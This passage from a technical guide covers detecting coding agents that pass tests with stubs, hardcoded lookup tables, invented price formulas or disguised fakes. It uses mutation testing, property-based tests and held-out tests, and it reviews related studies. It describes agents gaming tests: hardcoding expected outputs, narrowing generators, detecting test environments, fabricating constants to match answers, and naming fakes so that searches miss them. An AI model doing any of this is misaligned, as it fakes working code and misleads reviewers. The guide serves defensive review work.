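All the name searches depend on the agent having chosen a suspicious name. If the agent calls the fake `RateProvider` and puts it in `shop/rates.py`, neither the import rule nor the package search would flag it. Ludo Technologies' Python lint rule *mock-keyword-in-code*, which is off by default, looks for words such as "fake" and "foo" in names and text, so it would miss `RateProvider` too.

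The following table applies the defences to variations of version F. It assumes that the production server has the setting that selects the fake.

| Where the fake is and when the program uses it | Import rule | Key check at start-up | Check of the client's class | Search of package for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `FakeCarrier` in `shop/tests`, without a key | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches |
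| `FakeCarrier` in `shop/clients.py`, without a key | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches only if it reads file contents |
| `RateProvider` in `shop/rates.py`, without a key | Misses | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| `RateProvider` in `shop/rates.py`, when `REGION` is not set | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Preset prices inside `HttpCarrier`, with or without a key | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

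A better search uses the method's name, which the agent can't choose as freely. Anything that replaces the carrier has to handle calls to `get_rate`, so `grep -rn "def get_rate" shop/` will normally list the fake whatever its class is called. The reviewer then checks whether each result contacts the carrier. In version F, the search returns three results, one of which never contacts the carrier. The search also lists the method in `HttpCarrier`, where the reviewer would see any preset prices.

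For Rust, rustqual automates a narrow part of this by reporting interface implementations that consist entirely of stubs, such as `todo!` or default values. A fake with a table of prices would pass because it contains more than stubs.

### Whether to allow declared fakes

The strictest policy forbids every fake in a production folder. Wikimedia comes close by forbidding production code from depending on test classes or development-only libraries. Such a rule is easy to explain, and nobody has to judge whether a particular fake is acceptable.

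However, developers often need a fake outside the tests, for a demonstration or because the real service isn't ready. Microsoft's *Fake Services Inner Dev Loop* recommends fakes to teams that would otherwise wait for another team's service. Banning these fakes may also lead developers to hardcode data instead, which is harder for reviewers to find than a class called `FakeCarrier`. Airbnb's *GraphQL Data Mocking at Scale with LLMs and @generateMock* says that engineers waiting for a server often hardcode data into the screens they are building.

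Allowing declared fakes is probably the better policy for most teams, as long as nobody can select one by accident. Bitwarden's *Enum ApiClient* shows a clear way to declare them, using a client type with two variants, `Real` and `Mock`. The shop could keep its fake in `shop/demo` and use it only when someone sets `CARRIER_MODE=demo`. A missing key would then cause an error, and the production server would not start in demo mode. An import rule could allow only the start-up file to use that folder.

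A fake service avoids most of this work because it runs as a separate program at its own address. The shop's code always uses the real client, and a developer changes only the address it calls. The release needs no fake class, but the start-up check must confirm that the production server is set to call the carrier's real address.

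## Mutation testing to see whether the tests would notice a stub

Versions C to G of the shipping function all pass both shipping tests, but only G is genuine. Before relying on a pass, a reviewer needs to know which wrong versions the tests would reject. Mutation testing checks this by putting deliberate faults into the code and running the tests again.

### Mutants and the mutation score

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a `+` turned into a `-`. Each copy is a mutant. The tool runs the tests on every mutant, and if a test that passed on the original now fails, the tests have killed that mutant. If they all still pass, the mutant survives, which means the tests can't tell that fault from the original code. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed:

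score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

The second number is hard to know because some changes have no effect. A function that returns the larger of two numbers works the same whether it checks `a > b` or `a >= b`. No test can kill a mutant like this, called an equivalent mutant, and no tool can recognise all of them. *Evaluation and Improvement of Automated Software Test Suites* (Niedermayr, 2019) cites a count in which about 45% of the undetected mutants in seven Java projects were equivalent. Researchers often divide by all the mutants that ran instead, which makes the tests look somewhat worse than they are.

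*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) names the two assumptions that justify using small changes to represent real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis is that people write nearly correct programs. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch every simple fault will also catch more complex ones. Neither assumption covers the substitution of a stub for real code well, because a stub is not a nearly correct program.

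### Replacing the whole body with a constant

Extreme mutation is a better fit because it swaps working code for a stub. It removes a function's whole body, leaving only a fixed return value if the function is supposed to return something, and checks whether any test fails. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) used it in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* to define pseudo-tested functions, which the tests run but whose body can be removed without any test failing.

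The first example shows how a test can miss a forgotten stub. A class holds a number that starts at 0, with one method that adds to it and another that reports whether it is even. The only test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. This test runs every line of the class, but it would also pass if the programmer had left the adding method empty, because 0 is even too.

The obvious mutant of version G of the shipping function is identical to version B: it always returns 9.99, the price the 1 kg test expects. If the pull request contains only that test, the mutant survives, so a pass is no evidence that the function does more than return 9.99. Adding the 5 kg test, which expects 14.79, kills the mutant.

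A reviewer can try this without editing the function. Two lines in `conftest.py`, a file that pytest loads before the tests, replace its compiled body:

```python
import shipping
shipping.quote_shipping.__code__ = (lambda weight_kg, postcode: 9.99).__code__
```

If every test still passes, they would have accepted a stub. The reviewer then deletes the two lines.

The same reasoning applies to any function. Suppose each test calls it with some input xᵢ and requires exactly the output yᵢ. A function that always returns c passes all the tests if and only if yᵢ = c for every i. Two different expected outputs therefore rule out every constant, but if all the expected outputs are the same, a stub that returns that value passes even with a thousand inputs. Looser assertions rule out fewer constants. For example, any positive constant passes if the tests only require `price > 0`. Two different expected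 outputs also don't rule out the lookup table in version C, for which generated inputs work better.

The choice of constant affects whether mutation testing reveals a stub. For a function that returns a decimal number, Niedermayr and colleagues try 0.0 and 1.0, and the 1 kg test kills both. Their tool would therefore count `quote_shipping` as tested even if that were its only test, although version B passes that test. A reviewer looking for stubs should take the constants from the tests' expected values, since a hardcoded output is likely to match one of them.

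A function counts as pseudo-tested only if every replacement survives, but a stub can go unnoticed if just one does. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) calls a function partially tested if one replacement survives and another doesn't. For a function that checks web pages for harmful content, the dangerous stub is `return True`, which the tests may miss even if they catch `return False`.

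### How common pseudo-tested functions are

Four studies have counted pseudo-tested functions in Java, where functions are called methods. The second, *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018), repeated the first study's analysis with a different tool and mostly different projects. Niedermayr's dissertation then covered 19 projects, and Betka and Wagner studied commercial software from the semiconductor industry.

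| Study | Code analysed | Share of methods that were pseudo-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Niedermayr and colleagues | 14 open-source projects | Mean of 11.4% in projects with unit tests and 35.5% in projects with system tests |
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | 21 open-source projects, 28,808 methods | 9% overall; between 1% and 46% per project |
| Niedermayr | 19 open-source projects | Median of 10.1%, as Betka and Wagner report it |
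| Betka and Wagner | One company's project, 2,041 methods | 14% |

In a typical project, you could empty about one in ten of the functions the tests run, and the tests would still pass. The rate is much higher for system tests, which run a large part of the program and check only the final result. If a pull request's main evidence is one long test of the whole application, a reviewer may therefore learn little from it about any single function.

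The figures probably understate how many stubs would pass the tests. They count only functions whose tests still passed with every replacement, and the replacements were values such as 0, 1 and the empty string that weren't chosen to match the tests.

Many pseudo-tested functions don't matter much. Betka and Wagner examined 25 of them. Eight had tests with no assertions, and three had tests that left something out, such as a table's header row. The other 14 did side jobs such as logging, which the tests ran but weren't meant to check. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing.

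Some failures are hard to see by reading the test. One method in the Apache Commons IO library should write the same data to two outputs, and its test compared the two outputs. When the method was emptied, both outputs were empty, so the test still passed. In another Apache library, a test called a comparison function on a list of word pairs but never checked the results. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair in the test was wrong.

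A merge gate that blocks on every surviving mutant would therefore annoy people for little benefit. A better gate would require tests to kill mutants only in functions that fulfil a claim in the pull request, such as `quote_shipping`. The two developers Betka and Wagner interviewed also said they would probably not fix a pseudo-tested method during code review, because they have other priorities by then. This matters less if the reviewer can send the surviving mutant back to a coding agent.

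### Why Descartes skips constant stubs

The best-known tool for extreme mutation is Descartes, an extension of the Java mutation tool PIT. In *Descartes*, Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry (2018) compared the tool with PIT's standard engine on 21 projects. On Spoon, a library for analysing Java code, Descartes made 4,713 mutants and finished in under two and a half hours, while the standard engine made 43,916 and took nearly 57 hours. Across projects, the two engines' scores were moderately correlated (0.6). Tests can catch every extreme mutant of a method and still have gaps. In one such case, the standard engine changed a boundary value and no test failed.

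By default, Descartes would not analyse a Java translation of version B. STAMP, the research project behind the tool, lists methods that return constant values, along with empty methods that have no return value, among the "stop methods" that Descartes skips because they may cause false positives. STAMP documents an `exclude` setting that brings chosen kinds of method back into the analysis. The 2018 study of 21 projects also left out methods that return a literal, so its 9% contains no stubs of that type.

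Skipping them makes sense because the tool is meant to find real logic that the tests don't check. Turning the filter off wouldn't help much. Descartes would replace 9.99 with 0.0 and then 0.1, the 1 kg test would kill both mutants, and the stub would look well tested. So a search for constant returns has to come first, and extreme mutation should be used only on functions that contain some logic.

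### Mutation results for agent-written tests

An agent that writes a function often writes its tests too, so how much a passing run proves depends on the quality of those tests. Three studies from 2026 used mutation testing to measure that quality.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, July 2026) is the least favourable to the models. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 received one prompt to write tests for a Python module. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, August 2026) compares tests from a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks with tests from Django and pandas, two large projects written mainly by people. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, November 2026) looks at tests that agents added while fixing issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in Python projects.

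| Study | Where the mutants were | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Otterson | Anywhere in five modules, counting only mutants that the existing tests had missed | 24% to 84% for suites written in one go |
| Leith | In lines changed by the commit that added the test | 53.2% for Claude's tests, 48.0% for Django's, 45.0% for pandas' |
| Goel and colleagues | In code the agent had changed | 68.1% for the tests agents added, 45.6% for existing tests in the same files, 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests |

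These percentages don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Leith scored each test separately, so a mutant that another test would have caught still counted as a survivor. Goel and colleagues ran all the tests from a patch together, which kills more mutants. Otterson's model wrote its tests from a single prompt, while the agents in the other two studies wrote theirs as they worked on a codebase. Otterson also didn't try to remove equivalent mutants, so the true rates in that study are somewhat higher. Only comparisons within a study mean much. Leith similarly says that a higher mutation score is usually better, but that nobody has established what any particular score means for catching real bugs.

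Leith's comparison is the most direct evidence on how models' tests compare with people's. It rules out, at 95% confidence, that Claude's tests were more than half a percentage point worse than Django's on this measure. Leith also undid the change that came with each test and reran the test, which should then fail. 96.6% of Claude's tests did, as did 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of pandas'. But like GitHub's rule that a new test must fail on the old code, this check proves little when the change adds a whole new function.

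In the study by Goel and colleagues, the agents' tests scored lower than the benchmark's (68.1% against 77.1%), but the agents' figure covers only the tests they added, while the benchmark's covers the project's existing tests as well as those written for the fix. Comparing the agents' tests with the existing ones favors the agents, because nobody wrote the existing tests for the new code. More usefully, the agents' tests caught 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests had missed, or 22.7% of all those missed, so agent-written tests are worth running even alongside a good suite.

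In Otterson's study of five modules, the result depended heavily on the code. The model's first attempt killed 84% of the remaining mutants in one module and 24% in another. The project's existing tests had killed none of the second module's 255 mutants because no test imported the file. Someone looking at the test folder would have seen a suite, but every test in it could have passed with that module's functions replaced by stubs.

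Otterson then gave the surviving mutants to a second model, called the critic, and asked it to write tests that would kill them. In a pre-registered experiment, the critic started from 20 saved suites for four of the modules. When the critic was Claude Sonnet 5 again, it killed a mean of 78% of the remaining mutants (95% interval: 59% to 94%). The model could therefore easily repair most of the weakness in the first drafts once it knew which faults its tests had missed. The interval is wide because results differed so much between modules. In one module, the critic always killed only half of the survivors.

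None of the three studies examined the tests an agent writes for its own stub. They all measured tests of code that the researchers had reason to think was real. Goel and colleagues used only patches that had already solved the task, and Leith's tool worked.

Goel and colleagues found that 52.0% of the patches that included tests and had a traceable history had all their tests written after the last necessary change to the code. The record showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards in only 8.7% of these patches. Tests written last can still be good, but the quickest way to write one is to run the function and copy its output.

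### Running it on changed functions only

Mutation testing is slow on a whole codebase. Betka and Wagner's project had 11,424 unit tests that normally ran in 12 seconds. Extreme mutation took 13 minutes, PIT's default set of changes took 37 minutes, and its full set took just over four hours.

A pull request needs only a small part of this. The time is roughly the number of mutants multiplied by the time to run the tests that reach each one. In Betka and Wagner's project, 2,706 extreme mutants took 13 minutes, or about 0.3 seconds each. At that rate, a pull request that changes ten functions, with two constants tried in each, would need 20 mutants and take about six seconds, plus the time to start the tool. Even running the full 12-second suite for every mutant would take only four minutes.

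The procedure for one pull request is short:

1. List the functions that the diff adds or changes.
2. Run the tests once to confirm that they pass and to record which tests reach each function.
3. Replace one function's body with a constant taken from the tests' expected values, and run the tests that reach it.
4. Restore the function and repeat for the next constant or function.
5. Report each function for which some constant passed every test.

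Existing tools do parts of this. The Descartes project includes a prototype that looks for pseudo-tested methods in GitHub commits and pull requests. For Python, mutmut stores earlier results to work incrementally and selects the tests that each mutant needs. However, mutmut makes small changes instead of replacing function bodies, so a team would have to write its own script to replace bodies with constants.

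Setting up the tests can take more effort than running them. Goel and colleagues had to drop 116 of the 387 benchmark tasks they planned to use. In nearly all of those, the tests didn't run properly on the original code, mostly because of differences in the environment. A team whose tests already run on every pull request has already done this setup.

Asking a model to kill surviving mutants costs little. In Otterson's second experiment, using Claude Sonnet 5 as critic killed 457 more mutants for $11.14, or about 2.4 cents each. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra instead cost about 0.4 cents per extra kill, largely because its replies were much shorter.

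Leith found that low kill rates can help identify defective tests, even though the scores have no absolute meaning. Of Claude's tests, five of the 42 with the lowest kill rates had a real defect, compared with none of the 25 with the highest. A reviewer with time to read only a few tests could start with the lowest-scoring ones.

### Why a high score does not clear versions C and D

Extreme mutation gives the same result for C, D and G because it replaces the function's body with a constant, and the three versions differ only in the body. With both shipping tests in place, every constant fails in all three cases. This is useful because it shows that the tests would reject version B, but it doesn't evaluate the code that the agent delivered.

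Smaller mutants do depend on the code, and here the stand-in can easily outscore the genuine version:

| Version | Change | With both shipping tests |
|---|---|---|
| C | Raise a price in the lookup table | Killed |
| C | Raise the default price for inputs not in the table | Survives |
| D | Raise any of the three prices in the formula | Killed |
| D | Divide by the weight instead of multiplying | Killed by the 5 kg test |
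| D | Add the regional surcharge for every postcode | Survives |
| G | Send the carrier `None` instead of the weight | Survives |
| G | Send the carrier `None` instead of the postcode | Survives |

The formula in version D contains many numbers and operators, and changing almost any of them changes the price. Version G contains a single call, and the test double returns its preset price whatever the function sends it, so corrupting the request doesn't change the test results. This is common in code that connects to a service. When Goel and colleagues used mutmut to list every possible mutant in the agents' patches, changes to call arguments were the largest group, at 43.3%.

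The survivors in version G show a gap in the tests. If the 1 kg test also required `carrier.get_rate.assert_called_once_with(1, "10115")`, it would kill both of G's mutants, and version D would fail it. The survivor in version C also shows that no test covers a parcel outside the table. But a tool may not produce every mutant in the list. The current version of mutmut changes only code inside functions, so it would not mutate the prices if the agent had put the table at the top of the file.

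Trying to raise the score can make the tests worse. Suppose an agent has delivered version D and the reviewer asks it to kill the surviving surcharge mutant. The agent needs a postcode that doesn't start with 1, so it picks one in Munich. The formula gives 6.19 for one kilo, and the agent adds a test that expects 6.19. This kills the mutant and raises the score, but the test suite now has an invented price as an expected result.

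Mutation testing encourages this because it takes the current program as the standard. Chang and colleagues, whose system has one model write tests and another write mutants, treat the program under test as free of bugs while the two compete. A test that already fails on the original program can't count as killing a mutant. Otterson's procedure goes further and deletes any new test that fails on the existing code, assuming the test is wrong. That is a reasonable way to remove a model's mistakes when the code works, but with version D it would delete the tests that expose the formula. Suppose a test set the carrier's double to return 7.40 for a one-kilo parcel to Munich and required the same price from `quote_shipping`. Version G would pass, but version D would return 6.19, and the procedure would discard the test.

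## Property-based tests against constants and lookup tables

Version C of the shipping function passes both shipping tests because its lookup table contains the two inputs they use. An agent can build such a table only if it has the inputs in advance. A property-based test generates new inputs each time it runs, so the agent has no short list to copy. The test has no expected price for a random parcel, so it checks a general rule that every correct price should satisfy.

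### Generators, properties and shrinking

Whoever writes a property-based test supplies two things: a generator, which draws random inputs of the right kind, and a property, which is a condition that must hold for each of them. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form:

for every x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

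Here f is the function under test and X is the set of possible inputs. The formula means that whenever x is a valid input, written pre(x), the property P must hold for x and the function's result. X is usually too large to test in full, so the testing library samples it. Hypothesis, the main library for Python, draws 100 inputs by default.

When an input breaks the property, the library shrinks it by trying simpler inputs, such as smaller numbers or shorter lists, and keeping any that still fail until it can't simplify further. The method comes from QuickCheck, a Haskell library that Claessen and Hughes published in 2000. In *How to Specify It!*, Hughes (2020) demonstrates shrinking with the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. Whichever list first breaks this property, QuickCheck nearly always reports [0, 1], one of the simplest lists with two different elements.

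Suppose the shop delivers parcels of 1 to 30 kg to 1,000 postcodes, which it keeps in a text file. This test checks that heavy parcels cost more than light ones:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from shipping import quote_shipping

postcodes = st.sampled_from(open("postcodes.txt").read().split())

@given(light=st.integers(1, 10), heavy=st.integers(20, 30), postcode=postcodes)
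def test_heavy_parcels_cost_more(light, heavy, postcode):
    with patch("shipping.carrier") as carrier:
        carrier.get_rate.side_effect = lambda kg, code: 5 + kg
        assert quote_shipping(light, postcode) < quote_shipping(heavy, postcode)
```

The `@given` line contains the generators. The `side_effect` line gives the carrier's test double a simple tariff of 5 plus 1 per kilo, which makes it a fake in Meszaros's terms. With a stub that had one preset price, the genuine version G would return the same price for both parcels and fail. The gap between 10 and 20 kg is there because carriers often charge by weight band, so a 12 kg parcel may cost the same as a 13 kg one.

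Version B fails on the first pair of parcels because it charges 9.99 for both, and the lighter one should cost less. After shrinking, Hypothesis reports a 1 kg parcel, a 20 kg parcel and the first postcode in the file. Version C also fails on every pair, because it charges 9.99 for every heavy parcel and at least 9.99 for every light one. Versions D to G pass.

### How large a table would have to be

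A table with k entries can pass any k example tests, so adding examples only makes the table longer. F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014) illustrates this with an imaginary programmer who writes only enough code to pass the tests. Asked for a function that adds two numbers, the programmer writes a branch for each example and returns 0 for everything else. A sequel, *The Return of the Enterprise Developer From Hell*, discusses an interview question that defined a function by a single example, turning "aaaabbbcca" into a list of letters with their counts. A function that always returned that list met the specification.

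Random inputs make this much harder. With 30 weights and 1,000 postcodes, the shipping function has 30,000 possible inputs, and version C hardcodes the answers for two of them. If a test draws 100 inputs uniformly, the chance that it includes either of those two is about 100 × 2/30,000, or one in 150.

A bigger table doesn't help much until it is nearly complete. If every input outside the table breaks the property, a table with m correct entries passes n random cases with probability (m/30,000)ⁿ. It would need about 29,800 correct entries, almost the whole tariff, to have an even chance of passing 100 cases.

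Hypothesis doesn't draw uniformly, so the exact figures will differ. The bigger exception is its `derandomize` setting, which makes every run use the same inputs, so an agent that can run the tests could record those inputs in a lookup table. A team that uses this setting for repeatable builds should also run the tests once with it off before merging.

### Properties that a constant satisfies

The calculation assumes that a wrong answer breaks the property, and often it doesn't. All of these popular properties can hold for a function that returns the same value every time:

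- The result has the right type.
- The price is positive.
- The same inputs always give the same result.
- Swapping two inputs makes no difference, as with the distance between two towns.
- Applying the function twice gives the same result as applying it once.
- A heavier parcel is never cheaper.

Any constant of the right type passes the first check, and any positive number passes the second. The other checks test whether one result is equal to, or at most, another. A function that always returns the same constant c passes these too, because c = c and c ≤ c. Running more cases would not expose the constant.

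F# for Fun and Profit shows the same problem in addition tests that use random inputs instead of specific examples. The tests require that the order of the numbers doesn't matter and that adding 1 twice is the same as adding 2 once, but a function that always returns 0 passes both. The rule that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged catches this function because it ties the result to the input.

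Hughes gives a less artificial example, a small library for search trees, which store data in sorted order. One group of properties checks that every operation returns a correctly ordered tree. Those checks would all pass if every operation returned an empty tree. Hughes planted eight bugs in the library, and these properties missed five of them.

Version C breaks the rule that a heavier parcel is never cheaper, since it charges 14.79 for 5 kg to postcode 10115 and 9.99 for 6 kg. But a test catches this only if the lighter parcel it draws weighs exactly 5 kg and goes to 10115. With uniform draws of weight and postcode, that happens once in 30,000 cases, so a test with 100 cases would find it in about one run out of 300. Shrinking would then find no other failing input, so the report would show one of the memorised test cases.

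Before relying on a property-based test, reviewers can replace the function's body with a constant, as in extreme mutation, and run the test. If the test still passes, it can't show that the agent's code does more than return that constant.

### Properties that a constant breaks

To catch constants, a property has to require different results for different inputs. A round-trip property does this by requiring that `decode(encode(x)) = x`. If `encode` always returns the same value, `decode` can't recover two different inputs from it. In the interview problem, writing out each letter as many times as its count should reproduce the original text. The fixed list does that only for "aaaabbbcca".

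A round-trip test can still miss other stand-ins. A function that gives every letter a count of 1 passes without counting anything. The test would also need to check that neighbouring entries have different letters.

Another option is to change an input in a way that must change the result, as the test with light and heavy parcels does. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in a tool for Amazon's CloudFormation service, where a function that computes hashes, short fingerprints of data, returned the same hash for every list. The test that found the bug generated two lists and required different hashes if the lists differed. The cause was a mistake with Python's `sort` method, but the same test would also catch a stub.

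The strongest check compares the function's output with that of a reference, such as a slow but simple implementation or the function's previous version. If an agent rewrites an existing price calculation, the team can keep the old code and compare the two on random parcels. A constant passes only the cases where the old code returns the same value.

*Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) reports that such comparisons found 61 bugs in about eight hours. AI agents used the Ephyra testing library to compare Rust rewrites of the standard Unix commands, the bash shell and the version-control program git with the originals. However, the reference has to be independent. If the agent that invented version D's formula also writes the reference, both may use the same invented prices.

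When there is no reference, metamorphic testing may help. A metamorphic relation compares the results of two or more calls whose inputs differ in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them. Hughes traces the idea to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu and describes their example of finding the shortest route through a network, where the shortest route from a point can't be longer than going to a neighbouring point first and taking the shortest route from there.

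A function that returns the same length for every route also satisfies that relation, so not every metamorphic relation catches a stub. A better test is to double all the distances on the map and check that the route length doubles, which catches every constant except 0.

The choice of property also affects how many cases a test needs to find a bug. Across the bugs Hughes planted, excluding one that corrupted the generated trees, comparisons with a simple model failed after 5.8 cases on average. Metamorphic properties took 56, and properties relating a single call's input to its output took 77. The slowest metamorphic property took 714, so a run of 100 cases would miss the bug about 87% of the time.

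Those numbers matter little for a constant, because a suitable property fails on almost every case, but they matter more for code that does the real computation on only some inputs. In one of F# for Fun and Profit's examples, an imaginary programmer writes a function that adds correctly if either number is below 10 and multiplies otherwise. It passed all the earlier properties, which either used small fixed numbers or also held for multiplication. A property with three random numbers exposed it after 38 cases.

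### Why version D needs a property about the carrier

The table compares the constant, the lookup table, the formula and the genuine function on four properties. For the first three properties, the test double uses the simple tariff from the test above.

| Property | B | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price is positive | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| A heavier parcel is never cheaper | passes | passes in about 299 runs out of 300 | passes | passes |
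| A parcel of 20 to 30 kg costs more than one of 1 to 10 kg | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| The quote equals whatever price the carrier returns | fails | fails | fails | passes |

The first three properties hold for any reasonable tariff. They can't be much more specific, because the genuine function should still pass if the carrier changes its prices. The tests therefore have to accept every tariff the carrier might plausibly charge, including version D's formula.

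Adding rules excludes some stand-ins but doesn't solve the problem. If the carrier always charges extra for islands, a test can require that, and version D would fail. The agent could then add an island surcharge to the formula, which would pass even though every price is still made up. A stand-in that follows any tariff the tests allow will pass every property that doesn't involve the carrier.

The solution is to generate the carrier's answer as well:

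```python
@given(weight=st.integers(1, 30), postcode=postcodes, cents=st.integers(100, 9999))
def test_quote_is_the_carriers_price(weight, postcode, cents):
    with patch("shipping.carrier") as carrier:
        carrier.get_rate.return_value = cents / 100
        assert quote_shipping(weight, postcode) == cents / 100
        carrier.get_rate.assert_called_once_with(weight, postcode)
```

The test generates the price at random when it runs, so nobody can copy it from the test file. Versions A to D pass a case only if the random price matches their own, which is very unlikely to happen even twice in 100 cases. The last line checks that the function requested the price for the right parcel, so it catches a function that always requests the price for a one-kilo parcel to 10115.

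This test changes only the carrier's answer and checks that the quote changes with it. The source check in dataflow analysis looks for the same dependence by reading the code. The test works however complicated the function is, but only on the paths it runs. Version E passes because the test double never raises an error. To detect Version E, the test can make `get_rate` raise a timeout error and require `quote_shipping` to raise the same error.

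Version F still passes, because the test replaces the whole client, including the part that chooses the fake. A function could also detect the double and behave correctly only during tests. Yao and colleagues have their AI auditor look for code that detects a test environment. Checking whether the real carrier behaves like the double requires tests against the live service.

### Properties written by language models

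Choosing good properties takes more thought than writing examples. Models can choose properties well enough to find real bugs, but a constant can satisfy many of the properties they write.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka et al., 2025) used 16 problems from HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks. Each problem's standard solution had a fault that only an extended set of tests had revealed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote property-based tests and example tests for all 16. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13.

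Two of the paper's properties are too weak to rule out a constant. One requires Fibonacci numbers to be non-negative, which `return 0` satisfies. The other requires a function to return `True` for any dictionary whose keys are all lower case, which `return True` satisfies. The Fibonacci test did catch a fault, but only because it used inputs up to 100 and the slow solution timed out, whereas a stub would have finished immediately and passed.

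Maaz and colleagues had a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.1 read 933 modules from 100 Python packages, propose properties, run the tests and review the test failures. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers checked a sample of 50 and judged 56% of the sample valid.

Their prompt told the agent to test only properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. That is sensible for an established library, but in a new pull request the agent that wrote the stand-in may also have written the documentation. If the only documented property of version D is that the price rises with weight, every test based on that documentation will pass. Properties meant to detect substitution should therefore come from the original request.

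Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including PyTorch, the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler, and reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, and 68 were still awaiting a decision. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The rest were wrong results, which a test can find only if it checks the output.

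They also had a language model classify a sample of 500 tests by what each mainly checked. After weighting the sample to represent all the tests, the most common kinds were:

| Main check | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A rule about one output | 47.5% |
| A relation between two runs | 21.3% |
| Agreement with another implementation | 19.3% |
| Rejection of an invalid input | 6.1% |
| A round trip | 3.5% |

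A constant is most likely to satisfy rules about a single output, but some of these rules do catch it. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that the output is in order, but not the rule that it has the same elements as the input. The classification doesn't separate rules that a constant satisfies from rules that catch it, so we can't tell from it what share of the tests a stub would pass.

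Naziri and colleagues conclude that models struggle to test behaviour that isn't visible in a program's output, which applies directly to version D. For example, the job scheduler cronie doesn't show whether it reads a line as a job or as a setting. To find out, one test first wrote 1,000 settings, the maximum, so that one more setting would cause an error. A shipping price doesn't show its source either, but a test can expose it more simply by generating the carrier's price.

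Model-written properties also raise false alarms. Naziri and colleagues looked at 30 failures from the agent's finished tests and judged only nine to be real faults. Someone should therefore check a failed property before it blocks a merge.

A pass needs checking too, because an agent can avoid a failure by narrowing the generator. On one PyTorch function, the agent found and reported a fault, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. In Tanaka and colleagues' study, the property-based tests for one problem missed a fault at zero and below because their generated inputs all started at 1. An agent could make version C pass the test with light and heavy parcels by limiting the generator to the two cases in version C's table, 1 kg and 5 kg parcels to 10115. Reviewers should read the generator's ranges, and any filters or `assume` calls that discard inputs, before trusting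 a pass.

### Whether anyone has measured substitution

These studies measured how well property-based tests find bugs in code that mostly works. No published study appears to have measured how often these tests catch constants, lookup tables or invented formulas that an agent wrote in place of working code.

For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked models to find them from the documentation. When the prompt told the models to use Hypothesis, a property-based testing library, they found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with that prompt, but with a more open prompt it stopped after exposing a single bug. Teams that ask a model for property-based tests should therefore tell it to cover the whole specification.

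The planted bugs were small errors, such as a reversed condition or a wrong constant. The benchmark also excluded bugs that tests could expose only with mocks, files or network connections. A missing call to the carrier is such a bug, so even the best score is weak evidence about version D.

Research on hardcoding has used checks other than property-based tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, found models writing the answers to test cases into their code. It detected reward hacking with held-out tests, language models as judges, a check for edited test files and human review.

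*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) scores a property-based test by the share of "property mutants" it detects. A property mutant runs the original function, then alters its output to break a documented property. Researchers could adapt this score to measure how well tests detect substitution. They would use mutants that return a constant, look up the answers to the visible tests, or calculate a plausible but invented result, and report a separate score for each.

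## Tests the agent has not seen, for placeholders disguised as real logic

The agent that wrote version D of the shipping function could read both expected prices while it chose the formula. A third visible test wouldn't help much, because the agent could add another surcharge to match it. A held-out test is hidden from the agent while it writes the code, so the agent can't tailor the formula to the expected price.

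An agent can fit a fake calculation to an answer even when it has seen only part of that answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user had revealed the first six characters of the answer. The agent made up a constant, used it in a chain of hash calculations and got a result that began with those six characters. The benchmark accepted the result, although the constant had no connection with the task.

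These two tests would expose version D, provided the agent hadn't seen them:

```python
@patch("shipping.carrier")
def test_price_comes_from_carrier(carrier):
    carrier.get_rate.return_value = 12.35
    assert quote_shipping(3, "20095") == 12.35

@patch("shipping.carrier")
def test_timeout_is_visible(carrier):
    carrier.get_rate.side_effect = TimeoutError
    with pytest.raises(TimeoutError):
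        quote_shipping(3, "20095")
```

On the first test, version D returns 8.59 and versions A, B and C return 9.99, so all four fail. Version E fails only the second test, and version F passes both.

Property-based tests can also catch version D, but they need a rule that holds for every input, and many requirements don't supply such a rule. A held-out test needs only one input for which somebody knows the right result.

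### Writing the tests and keeping them hidden

A team can write the tests before the agent starts and keep them back, or write them after the agent has delivered the change. A workable procedure does both:

1. Before the agent starts, the person who made the request, or a tester, writes tests for each claim in it and a few that combine claims. A second agent can do this if it sees only the request.
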